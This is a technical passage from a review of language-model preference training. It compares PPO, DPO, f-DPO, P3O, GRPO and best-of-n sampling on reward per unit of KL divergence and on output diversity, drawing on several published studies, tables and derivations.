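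Plain QEMPO has the second drawback because it drops the reference model. It maximises entropy subject to a floor on reward, and its optimum is proportional to exp(λr), where the floor sets λ. In the skewed hobby example, if every answer except gardening earns a reward of 1, QEMPO approaches an even three-way split as the floor rises to 1. That split has an entropy of 1.10 nats at a KL of 0.75, whereas model B had 1.04 nats at 0.69. For a given reward, the model with the most entropy is also the one with the least KL only when the reference probabilities are uniform.

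Dropping the reference model also removes a constraint that helps keep the text fluent. When Pan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B online on mathematics problems, entropy rose too high and the reward dropped sharply. Training became stable once they applied the term that increases entropy only when the model had answered correctly.

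## Which gets more reward per nat, PPO or DPO, and does it keep more entropy?

Published results conflict on whether PPO or DPO gets more reward per nat. On a film-review task, two studies from 2023 found that DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at the same KL. A third study from that year trained DPO on fresh samples instead of a fixed dataset and found that PPO got more reward per nat. Only one of the three reported entropy, and only for variants of DPO, so these studies don't show whether PPO or DPO keeps more of it. Entropy can't be inferred from KL alone. In a 2026 comparison of two versions of GRPO, the KLs were similar but one model ended with four times the entropy of the other.

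### DPO's lead on film reviews

For their film-review frontier, Rafailov and colleagues prompted GPT-2-large, which has under a billion parameters, with the first two to eight tokens of each review. The model wrote four reviews for each of 25,000 openings, and the researchers used the sentiment classifier's scores to turn each set of four into six preference pairs. DPO trained on these pairs. One version of PPO trained on a reward model fitted to the same pairs, and two others trained directly on the classifier's score. One of those two used a public library's default settings, and the other used normalised rewards and further tuning.

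DPO had the highest reward at every KL, even against the versions of PPO that trained on the true reward. Those versions had no reward-model error, so their lower reward must have come from the optimisation itself. Rafailov and colleagues suggest this happens because PPO's updates are noisy unless the trainer subtracts a good estimate of β log Z(x), the constant that cancels out of the DPO loss. PPO has to learn that estimate with its value function, which can be hard to train.

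DPO and PPO had slightly different targets in this experiment. The classifier's label always favoured the higher-scoring review, even when the two scores were almost equal. Because the labels were so consistent, the DPO loss keeps falling as the model widens the gap between the two responses, so DPO's implicit reward exaggerates small differences in sentiment. Optimising this exaggerated reward can only push DPO below the ideal frontier for the classifier's actual score. PPO's frontier was lower still, so PPO must have been well short of the ideal.

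A rough calculation suggests that both methods used more KL than the reward required. It assumes that every review is simply positive or negative, and that the reference model writes the two kinds equally often for each opening. Discarding the negative reviews and leaving the relative proportions of the positive ones unchanged would then give the maximum reward at a KL of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The lowest KL target for PPO was 3 nats, and the DPO-trained film reviewer on which Amini and colleagues tested their KL estimators had a KL of 6.76. If that model wrote only positive reviews, about 6.1 of its 6.76 nats added no reward. The extra KL could reflect unusual phrasing, which need not reduce variety, or repetition of a few themes, which would.

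KL also limits some kinds of narrowing much more than others. If a model gives only one kind of response but keeps the proportions within that kind unchanged, its KL from the reference model is minus the log of the reference model's probability of giving that kind. At 5 nats, a model can restrict itself to a kind of review that the reference model wrote once in every 148 reviews. Praise for the lead actor is probably more common than that. Repeating one complete review word for word would usually require far more than 12 nats, PPO's highest target, because the reference model hardly ever writes any particular long text. A model anywhere on these frontiers could therefore make the same point in every review while varying its wording.

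Rafailov and colleagues did not report entropy or any other diversity measure for these runs. Their closest evidence is a summarisation experiment with GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, in which they varied the sampling temperature. At temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next token and so gives the same answer every time, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time. At high temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to that of GPT-J with no fine-tuning, while DPO's fell much less. Human judges preferred PPO's more varied temperature-1 summaries to its temperature-0 summaries in only 17% of comparisons.

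DPO's stability at higher temperatures may mean that it gains variety with less loss of quality. It could equally mean that DPO has low entropy, because a very narrow distribution changes little when the temperature rises. The experiment also did not match the two models on KL.

### Other divergences in the DPO loss

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, repeated the film-review comparison and also measured entropy, to see whether DPO would keep more variety with a different penalty. Their method, f-DPO, works with a family of distances called f-divergences. Let u be the ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. An f-divergence is the average of some convex function f(u) over the reference model's responses. The function f(u) = u log u gives the reverse KL, and f(u) = −log u gives the forward KL. The Jensen–Shannon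 divergence is symmetric and related to both, and the α-divergences run from reverse KL at α = 0 to forward KL at α = 1.

The derivation follows that of DPO. At the optimum, the reward of a response equals βf′(u) plus a constant, where f′ is the derivative of f. The constant is the same for all responses to a prompt, provided that f′ has no value at zero, which forces the optimum to give every response some probability. It then cancels from the Bradley–Terry model, leaving the loss

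$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta f'(u_w)-\beta f'(u_l)\big)$$

where u_w and u_l are the ratios for the preferred and rejected responses. With reverse KL, f′(u) is log u + 1 and the loss is ordinary DPO. With forward KL, f′(u) is −1/u, which changes the incentives considerably. Raising the preferred response's probability can add at most β to the model's implied reward gap, however far it rises, while a modest cut to the rejected response adds a great deal.

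To measure the frontier of reward against divergence, Wang and colleagues again used GPT-2-large and a sentiment classifier. PPO trained on the classifier's true scores with penalty coefficients of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, and DPO used a single β of 0.1. They ran PPO with the divergence penalty inside the reward, as is usual, and with it as a separate loss. The separate loss worked better for every divergence except reverse KL, because the other penalties fluctuate too much for the value function to learn them easily. All the DPO variants still got more reward at a given divergence than either form of PPO.

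The accompanying plot of reward against entropy covers only the DPO variants. Reverse KL had the lowest entropy and forward KL the highest, with Jensen–Shannon in between. Wang and colleagues trained PPO models on this task but report no entropy for them.

They measured diversity more fully on Anthropic HH, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies, using Pythia 2.8B. Each model wrote 25 responses per prompt at temperature 1, with nucleus sampling, which discards the least likely tokens. The "required cut" column in the table below is calculated from the formula above. It shows the factor by which the rejected response's probability must fall to express a reward gap of 2 at β = 0.1, if the preferred response's probability doesn't change.

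| Divergence | Required cut | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (ordinary DPO) | 485 million | 67.19% | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 970 million | 66.80% | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 656 | 59.77% | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 121 | 61.72% | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 48 | 57.42% | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 21 | 54.30% | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

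Wang and colleagues read the results as a trade-off between alignment and diversity that developers can adjust by choosing the divergence. But the forward-KL model may have kept its entropy mainly because it stayed closer to the reference model. The same preferences require a far smaller change under forward KL than under reverse KL, and entropy rises almost exactly as the required change shrinks. Ordinary DPO with a larger β or fewer training steps might have done as well. The table gives no KL for any of the models, so it can't rule this out.

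The accuracies show the same pattern. Accuracy here is presumably the share of held-out pairs in which the model favours the response that people preferred, so chance is 50%. All six percentages are whole multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test on 256 pairs and a standard error of about 3 points. If so, the forward-KL model was barely distinguishable from chance, and the gap between reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon is a single pair. GPT-4's verdicts were less favourable to reverse KL than the accuracies were, and on MT-Bench it preferred the Jensen–Shannon model to the ordinary DPO model.

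Temperature affected the variety of wording more than the choice of divergence did. Raising it from 1 to 1.4 lowered self-BLEU for ordinary DPO from 0.880 to 0.798, almost twice the improvement from switching to forward KL at temperature 1. Lowering it from 1 to 0.6 also reduced ordinary DPO's self-BLEU, to 0.867, which suggests slightly more variety, but distinct-2 fell from 0.151 to 0.062, which suggests much less. A self-BLEU difference of a few hundredths is therefore weak evidence by itself.

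The table has no row for PPO. Wang and colleagues compared PPO with f-DPO on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rated f-DPO's answers as comparable or better, but they tested quality, not diversity. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) argues that the choice of penalty is a neglected way to limit the collapse of diversity when models are trained online on automatically checked answers, for example with GRPO.

### PPO's lead over online DPO

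*Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) found the opposite ranking of PPO and DPO, but it used online DPO, in which the current model wrote two responses to each prompt and a learned reward model supplied the preference. The winner was chosen according to the Bradley–Terry model, so a response with a reward of 3 beat one with a reward of 1 with a probability of 88%. In the film-review experiment, the response with the higher reward always won.

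Wu and colleagues also included their own method, P3O, which draws two responses per prompt but updates the model as a policy-gradient method would. It raises the log of the ratio between the two responses' probabilities in proportion to the difference in their rewards, after subtracting a KL penalty from each. P3O therefore needs no value function, which Wu and colleagues show removes a weakness of PPO. Adding 10 to every reward for a given prompt doesn't change the preferences, but it changes PPO's updates because the value function has to learn the new level first. The updates of P3O and DPO stay the same.

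One study plotted reward against KL for P3O, PPO and online DPO on summarising Reddit posts, using a six-billion-parameter model and 200 test prompts, with a measurement every 500 training steps. P3O had the best trade-off between reward and KL. Online DPO learned faster, but its KL was 25% higher than P3O's at the same reward. Online DPO could reach a higher reward than PPO, but PPO got more reward per nat.

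The evidence from Anthropic HH is less clear. Wu and colleagues plotted PPO with one version of P3O and online DPO with another, so no plot shows both PPO and DPO. P3O had the better frontier in both cases. The best direct comparison of PPO and DPO uses the statistics for each method's highest-reward checkpoint.

| Model | Reward | Gain over reference | KL (nats per response) | Gain per nat | Tokens per response |
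|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −1.195 | 0 | 0 | – | 113 |
| PPO | −0.613 | 0.582 | 7.02 | 0.083 | 109 |
| P3O | −0.302 | 0.893 | 9.83 | 0.091 | 80 |
| Online DPO | −0.298 | 0.897 | 12.01 | 0.075 | 89 |

PPO gained slightly more reward per nat than online DPO, but it stopped at a much lower KL, and the first few nats usually add the most reward. Comparing the two at equal KL requires an assumption about how DPO's reward rose between 0 and 12 nats. If it rose in a straight line, DPO had gained 0.52 by the time its KL reached 7.02, less than PPO's 0.58. If it rose with the square root of KL, DPO had gained 0.69 by then, more than PPO. A straight line fitted the summarisation results well, which favours PPO, but these four rows are compatible with either method being ahead.

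Online DPO won 49.5% of comparisons with P3O when the reward model judged them, but only 45.4% when GPT-4 did, which suggests that DPO's extra KL divergence did some harm. Wu and colleagues did not measure whether it also made the answers less varied.

### Why the rankings differ

The most obvious difference between the studies is that the film-review experiments used offline DPO, while Wu and colleagues used online DPO. The two rankings therefore concern different algorithms, and a result for one may not hold for the other. Tang and colleagues examined the effect of online sampling by itself.

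Tuning probably mattered as well. Wu and colleagues tried five learning rates for PPO, kept the one with the best frontier, and used it for online DPO and P3O without further search, which favoured PPO. Rafailov and colleagues did try to improve PPO for the film-review task, but PPO has many more settings to get wrong. Wang and colleagues based their PPO on a public library. A later result suggests that well-tuned online methods can reach much the same frontier. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares PPO with an online method that learns the value of each token choice. Across a range of penalty coefficients, the two methods' final rewards and KLs on Reddit summaries and Anthropic HH were so similar that the differences looked like noise. That comparison did not include DPO, but it suggests that a large deficit for PPO is more likely to come from its implementation than from online training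 itself.

The rewards differed too. The film-review frontiers measure how well each method optimises a known goal, because sentiment is easy to predict and a classifier scores it without error. Wu and colleagues scored their models with the same learned reward model used in training, so their frontier would overstate the performance of a method that exploited that model's mistakes.

The ranking could also depend on when in training researchers take the measurements. Both the original DPO frontier and the P3O frontiers include checkpoints from the middle of runs. Wu and colleagues suggest that DPO moves towards its target distribution without aiming to improve reward at each step, so its intermediate checkpoints can have a poor balance of reward and KL even if the target is good. Each PPO update, by contrast, is meant to improve the penalised reward. Their explanation is a hypothesis, and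 DPO's good results throughout the film-review frontier count against it as a general rule.

*Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (2024) gives a theoretical reason why PPO and DPO might differ in diversity as well as reward. The two methods share an optimum, π*. PPO maximises the penalised reward, which is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL between the trained model and π*. According to the paper, DPO minimises the forward KL instead. If neither model can match π* exactly, the textbook expectation is that reverse KL leads to mode seeking and forward KL to mass covering. DPO should then produce a broader range of responses, including some poor ones, and PPO a narrower range of good ones.

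That would give PPO more reward per nat and DPO more entropy. The prediction is plausible, but the part about reward conflicts with the film-review results. The part about entropy depends on how badly the models fit π*. GX-Chen and colleagues showed with their two-peaked distribution that the direction of the KL makes little difference when a model is flexible enough to match its target. Language models are very flexible, but limited data and early stopping may still keep them from matching π*.

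### Entropy at a similar KL

Researchers who plot a reward–KL frontier usually have the entropy already. The plain estimate of KL is the trained model's average log probability on its own responses minus the reference model's average on the same responses, and reversing the sign of the first average gives the trained model's entropy. Suppose the two averages are −150 and −160 for a PPO model, and −120 and −130 for a DPO model. Both models have a KL of 10 nats, but PPO's entropy is 150 nats and DPO's is 120. If researchers published both averages instead of only their difference, readers could compare entropy at matched KL.

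Such a comparison would still need to account for length, because longer responses have more total entropy. On Anthropic HH, Wu and colleagues' PPO model averaged 109 tokens per response and their online DPO model averaged 89. If both had the same entropy per token, PPO's entropy per response would be about 22% higher.

*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds in a theoretical analysis that the change in entropy during policy-gradient training, which includes PPO, depends on the correlation between an output's advantage and its log probability. As in the four-answer example, entropy falls when the model already gives the better outputs higher probability and can rise when it does not. Training on the same task can therefore reduce one reference model's entropy a lot and another's very little.

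PPO loses further entropy because it usually makes several updates from each batch of samples. By the later updates, the samples come from a slightly outdated model, and the paper finds that this reuse amplifies the fall in entropy. RLOO, which updates only on fresh samples, retained more entropy than PPO-based methods in most settings. Clipping counteracts the fall by limiting how much entropy can change in one update. Some recent methods clip decreases in probability more tightly than increases, which allows entropy to rise more than it falls. PPO's entropy therefore varies with the implementation, and the result of any comparison with DPO could depend on the number of updates per batch and the clipping rule.

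The closest available measurement of entropy at matched KL also compares two policy-gradient methods. *ReCo* (2026) reweights GRPO's training signal to stop probability from concentrating on a few responses. The paper reports entropy and KL at several points while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, with each method. Entropy fell in both runs, ending at 0.1636 with ReCo and 0.0409 with ordinary GRPO, while KL stayed on a similar scale. The ReCo model's reasoning was also more varied, including in two case studies where it took more distinct approaches to a problem than the GRPO model at similar accuracy.

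The KLs were only on "a similar scale", so a difference in KL might explain some of the fourfold gap. But if the KLs were equal and the entropies are averages per token, as is usual in such logs, cross-entropy would have to differ by the same amount as entropy. That is about 0.12 nats per token, or roughly 60 nats over a 500-token solution. Ordinary GRPO would then have concentrated on solutions that were already likely under the reference model, while ReCo kept using less likely ones.

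## What do side-by-side diversity measurements of PPO and DPO models show?

In side-by-side measurements, PPO and DPO models differ little in diversity, and which one is more diverse depends on the measure. The supervised fine-tuning before preference training can affect measured diversity much more than the choice between PPO and DPO, and so can excluding bad responses from the count. None of these comparisons matches KL divergence, so a difference in diversity may only reflect that one model is further from the reference model.

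### PPO and DPO from the same supervised model

Differences in response length can easily distort these measurements, as an early comparison shows. In *Back to Basics* (2024), Ahmadian and colleagues reported distinct-n for PPO, DPO and training based on REINFORCE, an older and simpler policy-gradient method. The PPO model's responses averaged 16 tokens and the DPO model's 104. If words are picked at random from the same list of 100, the average distinct-1 is 0.93 for a 16-word response and 0.62 for a 104-word response. A gap in distinct-n between those PPO and DPO models is therefore weak evidence that one produces more varied output.

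*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska et al., 2026), from the student workshop of EACL, a European computational linguistics conference, comes closer to a fair test. Janiak, Moska and colleagues trained the same supervised version of LLaMA-7B separately with PPO, DPO and two relatives of DPO, KTO and ORPO, on a mix of instruction-following and safety data. KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad instead of from pairs. ORPO adds a preference term to ordinary supervised training and needs no reference model.

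Each model then wrote 16 responses per prompt at temperature 1 on four test sets. One set came from the same source as the training instructions, and the others contained new instructions, multi-step instructions and Reddit posts to summarise. The table averages the published scores over the four sets. The NLI score here is based on how rarely one response entails another and differs from the version Karouzos and colleagues use.

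| Model | Embedding distance (meaning) | NLI (logic) | EAD (wording) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.282 | 0.739 | 0.770 |
| PPO | 0.279 | 0.759 | 0.770 |
| DPO | 0.264 | 0.741 | 0.781 |
| KTO | 0.240 | 0.738 | 0.784 |
| ORPO | 0.289 | 0.754 | 0.800 |

PPO's responses varied more in meaning than DPO's on three of the four test sets and more in logic on all four, while DPO's varied more in wording on all four. Responses from KTO, a method closely related to DPO, varied even less in meaning than DPO's and slightly more in wording.

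These gaps are small. The largest difference in embedding distance between PPO and DPO on any test set was 0.041, whereas raising the supervised model's temperature from 0.1 to 1 increased its distance by 0.189 on the familiar instructions. Janiak and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for their quality ratings but not for diversity, so it is unclear how many of the gaps would reappear in a second training run. PPO had higher embedding diversity than the supervised model on two of the four test sets, although Janiak and colleagues conclude that every method except ORPO reduced it.

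The comparison also controls KL for only one of the two methods. Janiak and colleagues tuned PPO's penalty to keep its KL below 6, because the model began refusing harmless requests much more often at higher values. They set no limit for DPO and don't report its KL. If the DPO model ended at 10 nats, an earlier checkpoint might have matched PPO's variety of meaning. If it ended at 3, DPO would look worse than the table suggests, because it would have lost more variety at a lower KL.

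### Counting only good responses

A model that writes 32 programs which crash in 32 different ways would score well on most diversity measures. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, propose a measure that gives such a model zero. They call it effective semantic diversity, meaning the variety among outputs that are good enough to use. If a model writes K responses to a prompt, the score is

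$$D=\frac{\big|\{\,S(g)\;:\;V(g)=1\,\}\big|}{K}$$

Here V(g) is 1 if response g is valid and 0 if it isn't, and S(g) is the meaning of g. The numerator is the number of different meanings among the valid responses.

The formula requires a clear test of whether two responses mean the same thing, and computer programs provide one. Shypula and colleagues adapted 108 programming problems so that each prompt described the kind of input a function would receive but let the model decide what the function should do with it. A program is valid if it runs without error and returns a value on every test input. Two programs have the same meaning if they return the same outputs on all of those inputs, even if their code differs.

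Suppose a supervised model writes 32 programs, of which 16 run, and those 16 do 12 different things. Its score is 12/32, or 0.38. After preference training, 28 of 32 programs run and do 16 different things, so the score rises to 16/32, or 0.50. The preference-trained model is more useful to someone who wants many different working programs, even though a larger share of its working programs are duplicates.

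The test sets a low bar for both quality and difference. A program only has to run, and a function that returns the sum of its inputs counts as different in meaning from one that returns the sum plus one. But the test is objective and doesn't rely on another language model to judge the programs.

No such test exists for stories, so Shypula and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rate the quality of each story and the similarity of pairs of stories, both between 0 and 1. The score for a pair is the product of the two quality ratings and one minus the similarity. High quality can therefore make up for considerable similarity. Two stories with a quality of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.7 score 0.24, while two with a quality of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.4 score 0.22.

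### DPO, PPO and GRPO on open-ended programs

Shypula and colleagues applied these measures mainly to Tulu, a family of openly released models built on Meta's Llama. Tulu 3 has separate checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after PPO, and a later version, Tulu 3.1, used GRPO. The developers applied PPO and GRPO to models already trained with DPO. Shypula and colleagues label each model by the most aggressive method in its training, so their comparison of DPO with reinforcement learning (RL) is between DPO alone and DPO followed by RL.

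Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt under each of three prompt templates. The table gives effect sizes, which are differences in average score divided by the standard deviation. A positive number means the second model in the pair scored higher, and 0.8 or more counts as large. The RL rows pool PPO with GRPO.

| Comparison | Share of valid programs | Effective semantic diversity | Syntax | Wording | Embedding distance |
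|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised to DPO | +0.51 | +0.39 | −0.90 | −0.63 | −1.52 |
| Supervised to RL | +3.19 | +2.49 | −2.43 | −1.20 | −2.29 |
| DPO to RL | +0.10 | −0.14 | −0.60 | −0.78 | −0.01 |

Compared with supervised models, the RL models wrote programs that were more alike in syntax and wording but did more distinct things. DPO had effects in the same directions, but its gains in validity and effective diversity were not statistically significant.

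The third row compares RL with DPO directly, so it is more informative than the first two. Adding RL after DPO reduced variety of syntax and wording a little further and left effective diversity about the same. In the first two rows, RL appears to do far more for effective diversity than DPO, probably because the rows cover different models. The reported p-values fit 12 comparisons for DPO, which would include the older Tulu 2 models, and nine for RL, which would be three Tulu 3 models under three prompt templates each. Much of RL's apparent advantage would then come from Tulu 3's better training as a whole.

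In a second version of the test, programs had to return a short list of integers. RL again had much higher effective diversity than supervised training, but this time it scored below DPO, with an effect size of −0.44.

The findings reverse when only valid programs are counted. Among these, the RL models' programs varied considerably less in behaviour than the supervised models' did (effect size −3.12), while the differences in syntax and wording nearly disappeared. This means that much of the variety in wording that RL removed was in programs that didn't work. Effective diversity rose only because many more programs worked.

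For this second analysis, Shypula and colleagues used the share of program pairs that differ in meaning instead of the share of programs that are unique. A model that produces only five kinds of program can score at most 0.5 on uniqueness if ten of its programs are valid, and at most 0.17 if 30 are. The original formula would therefore have penalised the better model for producing more valid programs, whereas the share of differing pairs doesn't shrink in this way.

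### The same models writing stories

In the story results, PPO and GRPO can each be compared with DPO. Each model wrote stories for 100 prompts from a public collection. The table shows the published scores averaged over the three templates, on a scale from 0 to 100. Raw diversity is one minus similarity, with no adjustment for quality.

| Tulu 3 model | Quality | Raw diversity | Effective semantic diversity |
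|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, supervised | 57.2 | 58.6 | 19.4 |
| 8B, DPO | 88.4 | 31.6 | 19.2 |
| 8B, DPO then PPO | 89.1 | 28.2 | 18.8 |
| 8B, DPO then GRPO (Tulu 3.1) | 90.2 | 26.9 | 19.3 |
| 70B, supervised | 62.1 | 55.1 | 19.4 |
| 70B, DPO | 89.9 | 27.4 | 18.5 |
| 70B, DPO then PPO | 90.7 | 26.0 | 18.1 |

DPO roughly halved raw diversity and raised quality by about half, so effective diversity hardly changed. PPO and GRPO then reduced raw diversity by a further one to five points. DPO, PPO and GRPO differed in effective diversity by less than a point, which is too small to mean much because GRPO's score alone ranged from 17.8 to 21.4 depending on the template.

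These scores are hard to reconcile with the paper's statistical tests, in which effective diversity rose by a large and significant amount from supervised training to RL on the same task. In the individual scores, effective diversity fell in five of the nine comparisons. Both the tests and the scores show that quality rose and raw diversity fell. Shypula and colleagues also tested smaller sets of prompts for creative writing, argumentative writing and brainstorming, and found no significant difference in effective diversity between DPO and RL on any of them.

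Whether a model was trained with PPO or DPO can also be a poor guide to its diversity. Llama 2 Chat, which used PPO, and the DPO version of Tulu 2 were built on the same base model. At the 7B size, Llama 2 Chat had an average effective diversity of 3.4 on stories and Tulu 2 had 13.4. That gap is far larger than any in the table above, but the models also had different developers, data and supervised training. Shypula and colleagues sensibly left such pairs out of their tests.

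None of these results includes a KL divergence. PPO and GRPO training started from the DPO checkpoint, so those models may have moved further from the supervised model, which could by itself explain their slightly lower raw diversity. The Tulu weights are public, so anyone could measure the KLs, but the final checkpoints would give only one point per method, probably at different KLs.

### Where diversity falls during training

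When a model goes through supervised training, DPO and RL in sequence, measuring it after each stage shows when it loses output diversity. Karouzos and colleagues did this with 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks, including summarising, mathematics, coding, story-writing and contested questions. They used nucleus sampling at temperature 0.6.

Two of the Olmo lines have the same sequence of stages but different data. The Think line learns to reason at length before it answers, from about 2.3 million examples written by two teacher models. The Instruct line starts from the supervised Think model and trains on about 2.2 million more examples, which come from a wider range of sources and omit the reasoning. Both lines then go through DPO and a variant of GRPO that rewards answers a program can check. A third group, RL-Zero, applies RL to the base model without supervised fine-tuning or DPO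 first.

The table gives the change in average embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's. Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning before measuring, so the figures cover only final answers.

| Line | Supervised | DPO | RL | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

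In both lines, the largest loss of diversity came before any preference training. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep fall in the Think line to its data, since examples from only two teachers teach a narrow range of answers. Retraining on more varied examples recovered a median of 40% of that loss in the Instruct line. The data probably matter for the reason they give, but the Instruct line's supervised stage was also a second round of training on an already narrowed model, so its smaller loss doesn't isolate the effect of broader data.

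DPO reduced diversity much more in the Instruct line than in the Think line, partly because the Instruct model had more diversity left to lose. DPO removed 23 of the 62 percentage points remaining in the Instruct line (37%) and 4 of the 38 remaining in the Think line (11%). Karouzos and colleagues suggest that when a model's outputs are already alike, the preferred and rejected responses both resemble what it usually writes, so DPO changes the model little. The two lines also used different preference pairs, which may have contributed.

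The same RL method had opposite effects in the two lines. It raised embedding diversity by 4 points after Think's DPO stage and lowered it by 5 after Instruct's. A study of only one line might therefore conclude that RL restores diversity or that it removes more, depending on the line. Results also varied by task. On GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, RL removed 37% of the base model's diversity in the Instruct line.

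RL started from the DPO model, used different data and a different kind of reward, and had no KL penalty, so these figures don't show that it preserves diversity better than DPO. Its small effect might mean that it preserves diversity well, that little was left to lose, or that it barely changed the model. The KL between the start and end of each stage would help separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report it.

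The RL-Zero result raises the same problem. These models kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but on GSM8K they answered only between 50% and 61% of problems correctly on a single attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. RL-Zero may have stayed varied largely because it stayed close to the base model. Karouzos and colleagues list removing the KL penalty, as in RL-Zero, among the changes that might raise the final level of diversity. But the RL stages of Think and Instruct had no penalty either, so its absence can't explain why RL-Zero kept so much more diversity.

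Diversity also varied with the type of reward. RL-Zero models trained to follow instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, and those trained on code kept 88%. The result of comparing RL with DPO could therefore depend on the reward used for RL.

### Removing errors or narrowing the correct answers

Diversity can fall because a model gives fewer wrong responses, which is desirable, or because its correct responses become more alike. Karouzos and colleagues separate these two effects on six tasks where a program can check the answer. They measure embedding distance among all 16 responses to a prompt, then among only the correct ones. The part of the overall fall that also appears among the correct responses is narrowing, and the rest comes from removing errors.

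For example, suppose training lowers the distance among all responses from 0.30 to 0.10, and the distance among correct responses from 0.22 to 0.10. The overall drop is 0.20, of which 0.12 (60%) comes from correct responses becoming more alike and the remaining 40% from removing errors.

Narrowing's measured share of the loss varied greatly by task. It was 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions about format, and between 57% and 64% on mathematics. It was 38% on the first coding benchmark and less than 10% on the second. The coding figures may be too low, because sentence embeddings compare programs imprecisely. When Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of the code, they found that Think's correct solutions to the second benchmark were quite similar.

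Reduced diversity among correct answers makes repeated sampling less useful. Researchers often have a model attempt a problem 16 times and take the most common answer, which helps only if the attempts differ. On GSM8K, this raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but the Think model's by only 0.4. Think was already right 93% of the time, which left little room to improve, but its attempts were also nearly identical, so they added little information.

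On competition algebra, the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics and the Think model with its reasoning switched off both answered about 49% of problems correctly. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and it gained 15 points from taking the most common answer, compared with 7 for the Think model. This comparison can't isolate the effect of RL, because the Think model had also gone through RL and had not been trained to work with its reasoning switched off.

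### Why results for wording and meaning differ

Shypula and colleagues found that preference training reduced variety of wording in programs but increased it slightly in stories. EAD rose far more on Olmo 3's stories, from 0.23 to 0.80, than on the Tulu stories, but the two studies calculate it differently. Shypula and colleagues compare stories two at a time and use only runs of four tokens, which two long stories rarely share. All the models in their table of story results therefore score between 98.4 and 99.1 out of 100, and the reported gain from supervised training to RL is about 0.2 points. Karouzos and colleagues average over runs of one to five tokens, and single words repeat far more often than runs of four tokens.

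The studies also measure from different starting points. The 0.23 is for a base model, whereas Janiak and colleagues and the Tulu comparisons above start from supervised fine-tuned models. Within the Olmo lines, the RL stage alone lowered EAD on nearly all tasks. One paper can therefore report that post-training increases variety of wording, and another that RL reduces it, without contradiction. The starting point also matters for diversity of meaning. Kirk and colleagues measured PPO's loss of diversity against a supervised model, so their result excludes any diversity already lost in supervised training.

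When measuring diversity of meaning, the treatment of invalid responses can matter more than the choice of measure. In Shypula and colleagues' full set of programs, RL lowered embedding distance relative to supervised training but raised behavioural diversity, the number of different working programs. When they excluded invalid programs, whose differences had added to the embedding distance, RL lowered both measures, with effect sizes of −2.25 for embeddings and −3.12 for behaviour. The base version of Llama 3.1 is a more extreme case. In a comparison with two other Llama 3.1 models at a range of temperatures, it looked the most diverse by embeddings, although very few of its programs ran.

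Diversity measures that ignore quality therefore give higher scores to models with more varied mistakes, while those that include quality give higher scores to models with fewer mistakes. In a comparison of PPO and DPO, the better-trained model could score lower on the first kind of measure and higher on the second, even if both models' good responses were equally varied.

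## How diverse is best-of-n sampling at the same KL divergence?

Nobody seems to have measured whether best-of-n's responses to a single prompt are more or less varied than those of a PPO or DPO model at the same KL. In theory, best-of-n gets almost the highest win rate possible for its KL and can't make any single text more than n times as likely as it was under the original model, but it can still favour one theme heavily. It is also practical only at small KLs, because matching a trained model at 6 nats takes about 1,100 samples per response.

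### The best-of-n distribution and its KL

Suppose no two responses to a prompt have the same reward. Let u be a response's quantile, meaning the share of the reference model's output that scores no higher. A single draw from the reference model is equally likely to land at any quantile between 0 and 1. The best of n draws lands at or below u only if all n draws do, which has a probability of uⁿ. Differentiating gives a density of nuⁿ⁻¹, so best-of-n reweights each response by that factor:

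$$\pi_n(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\cdot n\,u^{\,n-1}$$

With n = 16, a response at the 99th percentile becomes 13.8 times as likely, and the median response becomes about 2,000 times rarer.

The KL is the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹) over the responses that best-of-n returns. The average of log u over those responses is −1/n, which gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

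The reward doesn't appear in this formula. Best-of-16 moves 1.84 nats from the reference model whether the reward model scores honesty or counts commas.

The table shows the KL divergence for several values of n. The win rate is the probability that the selected response scores higher than one fresh draw from the reference model. It equals n/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to score highest. The last column gives the number of draws needed to produce 16 responses to each of 500 prompts, the sample size that Kirk and colleagues used to measure diversity.

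| n | KL (nats) | Win rate | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 32,000 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 128,000 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 512,000 |
| 1,100 | 6.00 | 99.9% | 8.8 million |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | over 99.99% | 480 million |

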